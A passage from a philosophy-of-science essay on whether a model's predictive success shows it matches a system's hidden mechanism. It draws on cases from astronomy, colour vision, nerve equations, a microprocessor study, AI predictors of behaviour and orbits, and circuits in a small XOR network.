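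Astronomers once predicted new cases with a rule that described no mechanism, so its successes gave no reason to believe in hidden parts. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule gives 0.4 for Mercury, then 0.4 + 0.3, 0.4 + 0.6, 0.4 + 1.2 and so on, doubling the added amount each time. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, close to the rule's 19.6. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at 2.8, a distance the rule gives but where no planet was known. The rule failed for Neptune, discovered in 1846, which is at 30 instead of 38.8.

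Newton's theory of gravity also predicted the motions of the planets, but it had other kinds of consequences too. It implied that the spinning Earth should be slightly flattened at the poles, which no rule about the spacing of planets would imply. Expeditions to Lapland and Peru confirmed the flattening in the 1730s and 1740s.

### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used the history of science to argue that a theory's success is not a reliable sign of its truth. He listed theories that were successful in their day but referred to things that do not exist, such as caloric, a weightless fluid that supposedly made bodies hot. A realist can reply that many of these theories mostly fitted known facts or predicted more effects of a familiar kind. If only predictions of new kinds of effect count as success, the list becomes much shorter.

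A theory can correctly predict a new and surprising effect even if one of its hidden parts is false. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with a theory that light consists of waves. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, which he thought absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel believed that the waves travelled in the ether, a medium filling all of space, but physicists abandoned the ether in the early twentieth century.

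The discovery of the spot was good evidence that light consists of regular waves that add together where they meet, which physicists still accept, but it was almost no evidence for the ether. Light that passes the disc's edge travels the same distance to the centre of the shadow from every point on the edge, so the waves arrive in step and reinforce one another. This derivation needs the waves to add together, but it doesn't depend on what they travel in.

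Critics of this reply say that the idle parts of a theory are easy to pick out once scientists have replaced it. Many physicists of Fresnel's century could not imagine a wave without a medium. The warning is fair, but scientists can check a derivation in advance by removing an assumption and seeing whether the prediction still follows. The whirring coin machine passes this check only in part, because the predicted sound depends on something turning for longer after a larger coin but not on notches.

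### Patterns without matching parts

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a view between realism and instrumentalism. His first example was a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Some dots, chosen at random, have the wrong colour.

Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can instead send a short description of the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions, which need ten bits each. That takes 90 bits plus the length of the description. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it.

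He also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step. A cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one place further along a diagonal every four steps. Each cell only switches on or off where it is, so nothing in the grid moves, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid with far less work. In principle, gliders and other shapes could make up a chess-playing computer of about 10¹³ cells. An observer could then often predict what the cells would do by working out a good chess move.

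Dennett thought beliefs are patterns of this sort. We can predict that someone will duck when a brick flies towards them without tracing signals through their nerves. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought such predictions work because the brain contains structures that match the beliefs. Dennett replied that behaviour can be orderly without a matching orderly process behind it. To illustrate, he made similar bars in another way. He scattered black dots around five positions, then repeatedly chose a narrow strip at random and gave all its dots the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step printed ten black dots followed by ten white.

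The counter built from a ring of relays has a simpler pattern of this sort, "odd", which corresponds to no single relay. Such patterns can still help predict the effects of a change. Dennett's example was a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd where people can read it, whatever its typeface.

A short description of behaviour is weak evidence about what is inside a system, because Dennett's test is easy to pass. Dennett accepted that two people might predict a woman's behaviour from different accounts of her beliefs, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which account was right. McAllister notes that data contain many patterns, and asks how anyone can tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's idea to the objects that physics describes at different scales, and finds that it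 provides only part of the answer.

Realists explain a theory's successful predictions by its correspondence to the world, and Dennett agreed that this is sometimes right. A sailor off Maine does better with a chart of that coast than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. Instrumentalists need another explanation. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, describes Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism as the leading contemporary version of the view that science does not, or should not, seek truth. Van Fraassen compared theories to species, arguing that the ones we see are successful because scientists have discarded the rest. This explains why surviving theories passed earlier tests, but not why one of them would go on to predict something as unexpected as Poisson's spot.

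Dawid (2018), in *No-Miracles-argumentet utan vetenskaplig realism*, offers another explanation of success without realism. He suggests that very few theories fit the available data. If so, a theory that does fit has a good chance of predicting the next result. However, Moore's results imply that this is true of a sealed machine only under an added assumption, such as a limit on its number of states.

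Dennett declined to call his view either realism or instrumentalism. His view usefully separates two claims that the no-miracles argument conflates. The first is that the behaviour has the pattern a model describes, and the second is that something inside the system matches the model's parts.

### A model of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested how far prediction can go without a theory of each task. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments that they had rewritten as text, and called the result Centaur. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

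They held out a tenth of the participants for testing, and later tried experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a familiar decision task with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options, where the most similar training task had two. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table shows the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the model's average score.

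| Test | Centaur | Llama before the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. This is strong evidence that people's choices contain regularities that the specialised models missed. But in every experiment, Centaur receives a description in words and predicts a choice, so its successes are all of the same kind. They do not show that Centaur and people reach their choices by the same steps.

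Two other tests used different kinds of data, one of them nearly four million response times. Psychologists already knew from Hick's law that people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain. Binz and colleagues measured how uncertain Centaur's predictions were and fitted a statistical model relating this uncertainty to response times. The statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% when it used uncertainty from the specialised models. But the link between uncertainty and response time came from Hick's law and the fitting, and any accurate predictor of choices would give a good measure of uncertainty, however it worked inside.

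The other test used brain scans. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict the brain activity of 94 people doing the decision task, and these predictions were better than those based on Llama's. They fitted a separate statistical model for each person and brain region, which could pick out whatever was useful from Centaur's activity. So although this looks like the prediction of a new kind of effect, since they had trained Centaur only on behaviour, it shows that the activity contains relevant information, but not that the brain and Centaur process it in the same way. In a second set of scans, of five people reading sentences, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer of the network.

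In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition" because it proposes no mechanism. They argue that it could learn almost any regular data, including data from imaginary people whose memories improve with time or who remember long lists better than short ones. Established theories of the mind rule out such people. This is a good reason not to take Centaur's success as support for a particular mechanism. Orr and colleagues also count about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. That figure exaggerates the flexibility of the extra training, which adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, or 0.15% as many.

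They also raise the practical problem that many participants saw pictures or had to respond in real time, while Centaur read a description, and that nobody had yet given people the same text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs could rate a system that thinks as equivalent to one that does not.

Other critics looked for effects that differ between Centaur and people. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. Neuroscience News describes a later critique that found the model failed to respond to the intent of language. Several critics still value the data.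 *Centaur: A model without a theory*, for example, calls the Psych-101 collection a valuable resource.

Binz and colleagues left the step from Centaur to a unified theory for future research, but gave an example of how a predictor might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On Akaike's criterion, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

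The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that took a weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers find a better model, and could do so even if Centaur does not resemble the mind. The new rule is still a behavioural model, so its success does not show that people calculate an average.

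### A model of planetary orbits

Checking whether a good predictor has found a mechanism is easier when the mechanism is already known. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses planetary orbits, which Johannes Kepler described as ellipses and Newton later explained by a gravitational force.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. One step ahead, the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. At 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

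They then tested how the network extrapolated when it learned something new. If it represented orbits in Newton's terms, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets of such quantities and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

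In another test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. Under Newton's law, this is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They gave the network two true values from each test orbit, so that only the distance still varied, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not include the distance. For a simple comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

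The failure persisted when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They also gave three general language models from that year ten true values from each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

The first network had little need to represent forces to predict the orbits. The simulation ignored the pull of the planets on one another, so Kepler's ellipses described every orbit as well as Newton's law did. The two theories are behaviourally equivalent for predicting these positions, and no degree of accuracy could favour one of them. The later tests are evidence against a usable Newtonian model in the network, but they do not prove that it contains no trace of the force, since the extra training may have failed to use that trace.

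Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always produced legal moves, but when learning new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is enough to predict which moves are legal now, but two boards with the same legal moves can lead to very different games.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for nearby places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to make them more stable, and varied how many past positions they could use.

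| Past positions available | How well a simple formula recovers the force from the network's activity | How well it recovers the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network used only the last two positions, its activity represented the force very accurately, as Newton's theory would suggest. With 100 positions, it represented the ellipse more accurately and predicted the orbits better, so the better predictor was less Newtonian. To get the Newtonian network, the researchers had to build in something they knew from physics, that the next position depends only on the last two.

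### When a prediction supports a mechanism

Probability theory makes the difference between these kinds of success precise. Let M be a proposed mechanism, N a rival and E an effect that someone observes. Then:

P(M given E) / P(N given E) = [P(M) / P(N)] × [P(E given M) / P(E given N)]

Suppose the coin machine is equally likely to contain a wheel or relays. Either would always open the hatch correctly, so a thousand correct openings leave the two equally likely. Now suppose the probability that the machine whirrs twice as long for a 10p coin is 0.9 if it contains a wheel, but only 0.01 if it contains relays. Hearing the longer whirr once makes the wheel 90 times as likely as the relays.

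An effect can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's theory of 1915 gave the right amount, while defenders of Newton had to add something such as an unseen planet. The match supported Einstein's theory because he had not adjusted it to fit the shift, and because the shift was improbable if Newton's theory was true.

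The comparison covers only the rivals someone has thought of. A 10p coin is also twice as heavy as a 5p coin, and a motor that ran longer after a heavier coin would make the same sound as the wheel. The whirr strongly supports the claim that something inside runs longer after a larger coin. To find out whether it is a wheel, we would need an effect that a wheel would produce and a motor probably would not.

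Failing to predict a new kind of effect can also be strong evidence against a model. An accurate description of human memory has to include its limits, so Centaur is much less plausible as a description of the mind because it recalls far too many digits. This failure hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict which of two products people will choose.

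## Checking a model against the parts of the system

A whirr heard through the case of a coin machine is still evidence from outside. Someone who opens the case can look for a notched wheel, hold it still and see whether the hatch stops opening. Philosophers who study mechanisms have tried to state what such a search must find before anyone should accept a model as a description of a system's hidden structure.

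### Matching variables and causes

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) distinguishes models that explain a behaviour from models that only reproduce it. Someone once used a Tinkertoy construction set to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses, but nobody thinks its moving parts explain how people play. Similarly, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people multiply in a different way.

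A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, with little or no evidence that the system contains them. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. Craver thinks only how-actually models explain the behaviour. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this view into two requirements for an explanatory model. Its variables must correspond to components of the mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components.

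A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, a pendulum's length and the time it takes to swing are both real properties, and one equation relates them. We can use it to calculate either from the other, but only calculating the time from the length follows the direction of cause and effect, because lengthening the pendulum slows the swing and changing the swing doesn't lengthen the pendulum.

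Craver defends the standard as useful. A rooster's crowing predicts the sunrise, but nobody can delay the sunrise by silencing the rooster. People who know how a system's parts affect one another can work out what changing one part would do, and when the system's usual pattern of behaviour would break down.

He also lists signs that a part is real:

- It has a stable set of properties.
- Researchers can detect it by several independent methods.
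- They can use it to change other things.
- It exists in ordinary conditions and not only in contrived ones.
- Altering it changes the behaviour that the model is meant to explain.

Craver admits that no clear threshold separates real parts from useful fictions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, raises the deeper problem that mechanists have not said systematically what counts as a part. In the ring of four relays, for example, each relay passes Craver's tests, but "odd" corresponds to either of two relays being on, and it is unclear whether that pair is a part.

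### Parts without a place

*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) argues that good psychological models often have parts with no particular location in the brain. One example is ALCOVE, a model that sorts a new object into a category by comparing it with remembered ones. Its "attentional gates" give more weight to colour in some tasks and to shape in others. The brain must produce this effect somehow, but not necessarily in any one place.

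A second example, a model of how people recognise objects, contains a part that could not exist. The model builds an object from edges and simple solid shapes, and marks the features that belong together by making their units fire at the same moment. Its designers synchronised the units with special links that carry signals at effectively infinite speed. Distant brain regions do fire in step, but not through links like these.

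Weiskopf thinks such models still provide explanations, because they describe causes and answer questions about what would happen in other circumstances. He also argues that attentional gates pass Craver's tests. The gates affect how people sort objects, which objects they judge similar and what mistakes they make, and experimenters can change these effects with rewards or distractions.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued instead, in a 2011 paper, that psychological models are sketches of mechanisms that leave out some of the structure. They allowed that a component might be so spread out that nobody could describe its structure tidily. Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, answers that if anything so diffuse can be a part, almost every complex system is a mechanism and the claim has little content. For instance, economists can explain how a central bank changes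 the amount commercial banks lend without asking where the market is.

He supports his case with a model of working memory, which holds a few items in mind for a short time. In the model, a store keeps words by their sound, and silent rehearsal refreshes them. People find "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to recall in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but words with similar meanings don't cause this difficulty. The model also implies that people have to rehearse written words to get them into the store. Repeating something else aloud while reading the words should therefore remove the effect of similar sounds, and it does.

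This is good evidence for a code based on sound, and the experimenters got it without locating the store. But they acted on the store only through the task, so they had to assume that speaking aloud disrupts rehearsal and little else. Weiskopf also points out that researchers can damage a computer version of ALCOVE and watch its performance decline. This point is weaker, because such damage shows only how the model depends on its gates. Researchers would need to disturb people's brains or tasks to learn whether people depend on such gates too.

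Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "mechanism". An engineer who opens the ring counter can switch off the relay that is on and switch on the next, changing "odd" to "even". The parity machine's single stored item therefore matches a real difference that someone can set, even though no relay is dedicated to it. The infinitely fast links match something much vaguer, the fact that the units fire in step. They are only a tool for prediction when it comes to how the units do this.

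### Two models of hearing vowels

Researchers often cannot examine a system's parts. *Modeling Mechanisms* (Glennan, 2005) describes one such case, in which two models explain how listeners recognise vowels from different speakers.

The mouth and throat strengthen some frequencies of the voice more than others, which produces peaks called formants. The first two formants largely determine which vowel people hear. But the same pair of frequencies can be one vowel from one speaker and a different vowel from another, so listeners have to correct for differences between speakers.

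Louis Gerstman's model corrects for differences between speakers by using what the speaker has already said. It finds the speaker's highest and lowest values for each of the first two formants, then places each new vowel within those ranges. Ann Syrdal and H. S. Gopal's model uses only the vowel itself, comparing its first formant with the pitch of the voice and its second formant with its third.

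Both models had to account for the same recordings, in which 76 people each read ten words twice. All 26 listeners agreed on 1,199 of the 1,520 vowels, and both models classify these correctly. The models are thus equivalent for this set of data but differ in what information they extract from the sound and when.

Glennan calls it direct inference when researchers take a mechanism apart, and indirect inference when they put the whole system in unusual conditions and watch how it fails. Howard Nusbaum and Todd Morin used indirect inference in 1992. They asked people to pick out a vowel from a series of syllables spoken by either one speaker or a mix of several. In some trials they also removed the pitch and the third formant.

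| Sound | One speaker | Mixed speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Accurate and fast | As accurate, but slower |
| Without pitch and third formant | Still accurate | Much less accurate |

Listeners who relied on Gerstman's method alone should have made mistakes when the speakers were mixed, even with the complete sound. Removing the pitch and third formant should have hurt the performance of listeners who relied on Syrdal and Gopal's method alone, even with one speaker. Nusbaum and Morin suggested that people have both mechanisms and, when they can, use the faster one, which is based on earlier speech.

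The results are evidence against either model being a complete explanation. They are weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms, because a single process that combined whatever clues it had could fail in the same pattern. Both kinds of clue matter, but it is still unknown how the listener's brain divides the processing.

Researchers could infer one part of the system directly. Syrdal and Gopal measured frequency on a scale based on how people perceive pitch, while Gerstman used physical frequencies. Physiologists had found that equal steps on a scale of this kind correspond to roughly equal lengths along a membrane in the inner ear. This favours Syrdal and Gopal's description of the first stage, although Gerstman's model classified the vowels just as well without such a scale. Gerstman had designed his model for machines, so he had no reason to copy the ear.

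Glennan concludes that it is naive to ask which model is right. He thinks models resemble mechanisms in certain respects and to certain degrees, as maps resemble land. This view fits the vowel models, but whether a model matches the mechanism in a given respect can still be a matter of fact. For example, Nusbaum and Morin found that listeners do use earlier speech.

### Three receptors from colour matches

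Colour vision is a better test of what behaviour can reveal, because scientists built a detailed model of the eye's receptors long before anyone could measure a receptor. They shone a test light on one half of a screen and asked people to match it by mixing three fixed lights, called primaries, on the other half. Three primaries, but not two, are enough for people with ordinary vision to match any test light, provided they can add a primary to the test side when necessary. A primary added to the test side counts as a negative amount.

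Colour matches are usually explained by the eye's three types of cone, the receptors for daylight vision. A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so it does not distinguish between wavelengths. Two lights therefore look the same if each type of cone absorbs the same amount from both. The matches show only that three independent signals get through. An eye with more types of cone would give the same result if it combined their signals into three.

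Suppose that matching one unit of light at wavelength λ takes amounts r(λ), g(λ) and b(λ) of the red, green and blue primaries. Let l(λ), m(λ) and s(λ) be the sensitivities of the cones that respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Because the mixture affects each cone exactly as the test light does:

l(λ) = a₁₁ r(λ) + a₁₂ g(λ) + a₁₃ b(λ)

m(λ) = a₂₁ r(λ) + a₂₂ g(λ) + a₂₃ b(λ)

s(λ) = a₃₁ r(λ) + a₃₂ g(λ) + a₃₃ b(λ)

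The experimenter measures the amounts of the primaries, r, g and b, but does not know the nine numbers in the 3-by-3 matrix A. The first row of A contains the long-wavelength cone's responses to one unit of each primary, and the other rows contain the same for the other cones. Any invertible A predicts the same matches. Multiplying the amounts by A gives the cone responses, and multiplying those by the inverse recovers the amounts, so two lights have the same effect on the cones exactly when they need the same amounts of the primaries.

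Kalman's freedom to change coordinates applies here too. An eye with sensitivities l + m, m and s would make the same colour matches as one with l, m and s. A cone cannot have a negative sensitivity, which rules out many matrices but not the one that produces l + m, m and s.

People with certain kinds of colour blindness removed most of the freedom. They need only two primaries, and from the 1880s Arthur König and Conrad Dieterici worked on the assumption that such people lack one type of cone and have the other two unchanged. Take two lights that look the same to someone without long-wavelength cones but different to everyone else. They must affect the medium and short cones equally. If the lights differ by amounts d₁, d₂ and d₃ of the primaries, then:

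a₂₁d₁ + a₂₂d₂ + a₂₃d₃ = 0

a₃₁d₁ + a₃₂d₂ + a₃₃d₃ = 0

Someone without medium cones provides a similar equation for the first and third rows, and someone without short cones provides one for the first and second. Each row then has two equations, which fix the ratios between its three numbers. These ratios determine the shapes of all three curves, but not the overall sensitivity of each type of cone.

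The result depends on the assumption that colour-blind people lack one type of cone. Some physiologists thought that people with one form of red-green colour blindness have all three types but combine the signals of two, l and m. Two lights would look the same to such a person whenever they produced the same l + m and the same s. An experimenter who assumed a missing cone would then mistake l + m for the sensitivity of a single type.

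Researchers could check this only by examining the cones themselves. In 1964 two groups measured the light absorbed by single cones from human and monkey eyes and found three types. In 1986 Jeremy Nathans and his colleagues identified the genes for the cone pigments and found that some of these genes were missing or altered in men with red-green colour blindness. A year later Denis Baylor, Brian Nunn and Julie Schnapf drew single monkey cones into a fine glass tube and recorded their electrical responses to light. The three types responded best at about 430, 531 and 561 nanometres. After the researchers allowed for the light that the eye absorbs before it reaches the cones, their measurements predicted human colour matches well.

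Once scientists had used results from colour-blind observers to fix the matrix, the behavioural model described the receptors accurately. But they had started out knowing that lights add together, that the eye must absorb light to detect it, and that a receptor's sensitivity is never negative. They also couldn't learn from colour matching where the cones are or how the brain uses their signals.

### The fourth power in the nerve equations

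In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, a brief change of voltage that travels along a nerve fibre. They worked on the giant fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They fixed the voltage across its membrane and recorded the current, which let them follow the flow of sodium and potassium ions (charged atoms). They separated the two flows by replacing the sodium outside the fibre. They could not see how the ions got through the membrane.

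Their equation for the potassium current is:

I = G n⁴ (V − V₀)

G is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, V is the voltage, and V₀ is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow. The variable n lies between 0 and 1 and changes with voltage and time.

The fourth power describes a delay in the potassium current. After a step in voltage, the current rises slowly at first and then faster, but it falls at once when the voltage returns. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that Hodgkin and Huxley pictured several charged particles in the membrane that must all move before ions can pass, while the return of any one stops the flow. If four independent particles each have probability n of being in the right position, the probability that all four are in position is n⁴.

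Suppose n climbs from 0 towards 1, covering about 63% of the remaining distance in each millisecond. Then n⁴ takes 1.84 ms to reach a half. If n then falls from 1 towards 0 at the same rate, n⁴ drops to a half in 0.17 ms.

Hodgkin and Huxley used the term m³h for the sodium current, which starts and then stops even if the voltage stays up. In their model, three particles must move to let the sodium ions through, and a fourth, of another kind, can block the ions.

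Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that their equations' success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively had in mind, which involved particles. Equations of a very different form, they wrote, could probably have predicted the behaviour equally well. They added that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the potassium data better but was not worth the extra complication. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that none of their papers mentions channels. According to Craver, prominent scientists at meetings between 1965 and 1973 still asked anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word implied no mechanism.

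Experiments later confirmed that ion channels exist. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* dates this confirmation to 1976, when Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann used a method that can record the current through a single channel. It dates the first crystal of a potassium channel to 1998. A potassium channel consists of four protein subunits around a pore. In the kind that responds to voltage, each subunit has a charged sensor, and all four sensors normally have to move before the channel opens.

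The match with n⁴ is striking but not exact, because the subunits must also take a final step together after the sensors have moved. The sodium channel fits its equation less well. It is a single long protein with four similar sections, whereas m³ would imply three. The sensors in three of the sections move quickly and the fourth moves more slowly. The slow sensor helps trigger the blocking, whereas h is independent of m in the equation.

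Craver calls the correspondence imperfect and "merely fortuitous". That is fair for the number four, which Hodgkin and Huxley chose partly for convenience, but too harsh for the rest of the idea. The delay was evidence that several things must happen before potassium can flow, and the effect of voltage was evidence that something charged moves in the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley realised that this movement should produce a tiny current, which they could not detect. Other researchers detected it in 1973, so the idea of particles had led to a new kind of prediction as well as a better fit.

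Craver's main claim is that the equations do not explain the impulse, because n, m and h matched nothing known to exist. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*, disagrees. He thinks Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecules on purpose and explained how the behaviour of a whole cell results from many small events. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, also rejects Kaplan and Craver's standard. She points to neurons that have different channels but start firing in the same way. The detailed models of these neurons all reduce to one simplified model, which explains what the neurons share without matching the channels of any of them.

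These are reasonable objections to a general theory of explanation, but the question of correspondence is easier to answer by taking the equations one term at a time. The sodium and potassium currents were real flows that Hodgkin and Huxley had separated by experiment, so in 1952 those terms already represented what was happening at the level of the membrane. The variables n, m and h were predictive devices, and researchers needed other methods to find out which of their features had physical counterparts. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* questions whether even the finished model is complete, since the model treats the impulse as purely electrical, while a nerve also swells slightly and gives off heat as an impulse passes.

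### A processor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods of neuroscience to a system in which they could see and change every part. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from 1975 that ran early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and record the state of each one. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

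The chip's organisation is known. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, and gates form larger units, such as registers that hold numbers, an adder, and a decoder that turns each instruction into control signals. A clock synchronises these units. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would reveal this organisation.

They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started, much as neuroscientists study what people or animals can no longer do after brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. A researcher might conclude that some of these transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

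No transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*, because the game's program is stored outside the processor. Each transistor belongs to a circuit with a simple job, such as adding two digits, and one game may happen to need that circuit at a moment when the others do not.

Other methods had similar results. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a particular brightness, as some brain cells respond most to particular sights, but those transistors were only remotely connected with brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of whole regions, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical method that looked for patterns across all the transistors picked out the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but it did not identify the adder or explain how instructions work. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods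 had found structure in the data but had not meaningfully explained how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording had many real parts to work with. Each transistor has stable properties and they could manipulate it, and more than half also passed Craver's test of relevance, since disabling any one of these stopped at least one game. But the researchers lacked the right way of grouping transistors and a description of what each group does. The complete record contained enough information to find both, but so many groupings are possible that they did not find the useful ones using averages and correlations.

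One objection is that brains differ from chips in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledged. Brains are noisy, they have many types of cell, and neighbouring cells often have related functions, so damage to a region may be more informative than the loss of one transistor. These differences weaken any direct inference from the chip to neuroscience. But the experimenters reached the wrong conclusion about *Donkey Kong* transistors because their list of possible functions was wrong, and a neuroscientist's list may be wrong too.

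A more damaging criticism is that the experiments were poor. Starting a game takes a huge number of instructions, and whether it starts is a very coarse result. Someone who could write short programs for the chip might have it add pairs of numbers, disable transistors one by one, and see which digit of the answer changed, but they would first have to suspect that the chip adds. If disabling a transistor always changed the same digit, that would suggest the transistor was part of a stage of the adder.

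Engineers who do suspect this can learn much more from the same wiring. In 2013 Ken Shirriff used the photographs of the chip to trace the transistors that set its overflow flag, a signal that the result of a sum is too large to store correctly. He knew the flag's purpose from the chip's documentation and knew how designers of that period built logic gates, so he could follow the circuit gate by gate and check that it computed the flag correctly.

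## Why access to a neural network's insides does not settle how it works

Engineers who understood the 6502 chip knew that people had designed its parts to do particular jobs, but training sets the weights of a neural network, so nobody designs the network's parts for particular jobs.

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, run it on any input and record the value of each unit, called its activation. In one sense this tells them exactly how the network works, since they could redo its arithmetic. But a large language model does billions of multiplications for each word, and people who ask how it works want a much shorter description, such as "it finds the name that has appeared only once and repeats it". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such short algorithms inside networks.

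To claim that a network runs a short algorithm is to claim that the network and the algorithm share a structure. Someone has to specify which activations correspond to each variable of the algorithm, and the list of weights does not include this information.

One question is whether behaviour fixes the mechanism, so that all networks with the same outputs work in the same way. Sussmann's theorem gives a partial yes for minimal tanh networks, whose function determines their weights up to harmless changes. A separate question is whether a single network, with every weight known, has only one correct short description. Sussmann's theorem does not help with this, because it only recovers the weights, which this question assumes are already known.

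### A network with four hidden units

A small example shows how a completely known network can have more than one description. The network has two inputs, A and B, which are each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and it should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on. This task is called XOR. The four hidden units use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0:

p = ReLU(A + B)

r = ReLU(A + B − 1)

u = ReLU(A − B)

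v = ReLU(B − A)

The output is y = p − 2r + u + v, and the answer is "yes" if y is more than ½.

| Inputs on | p | r | u | v | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to carry out a given task. Researchers usually test the claim by ablating everything else, which means replacing the other components' activations with values that carry no information about the input, such as 0. If we set u and v to 0, the output is p − 2r, which is 0, 1, 1, 0 for the four rows of the table, so every answer is still right. If we set p and r to 0 instead, the output is u + v, which is also 0, 1, 1, 0. The network therefore contains two circuits that perform the task perfectly and share no hidden units.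 Each has two hidden units, so a preference for smaller circuits gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Ablating one unit at a time gives a confusing result. Units u and v do the task without r, and the full network needs r only to cancel p. Yet ablating r alone makes the network wrongly answer "yes" when both inputs are on, which suggests that r is essential. The result also depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. Setting p to 0 leaves all four answers right, but setting it to its average value of 1 makes the network answer "yes" when neither input is on.

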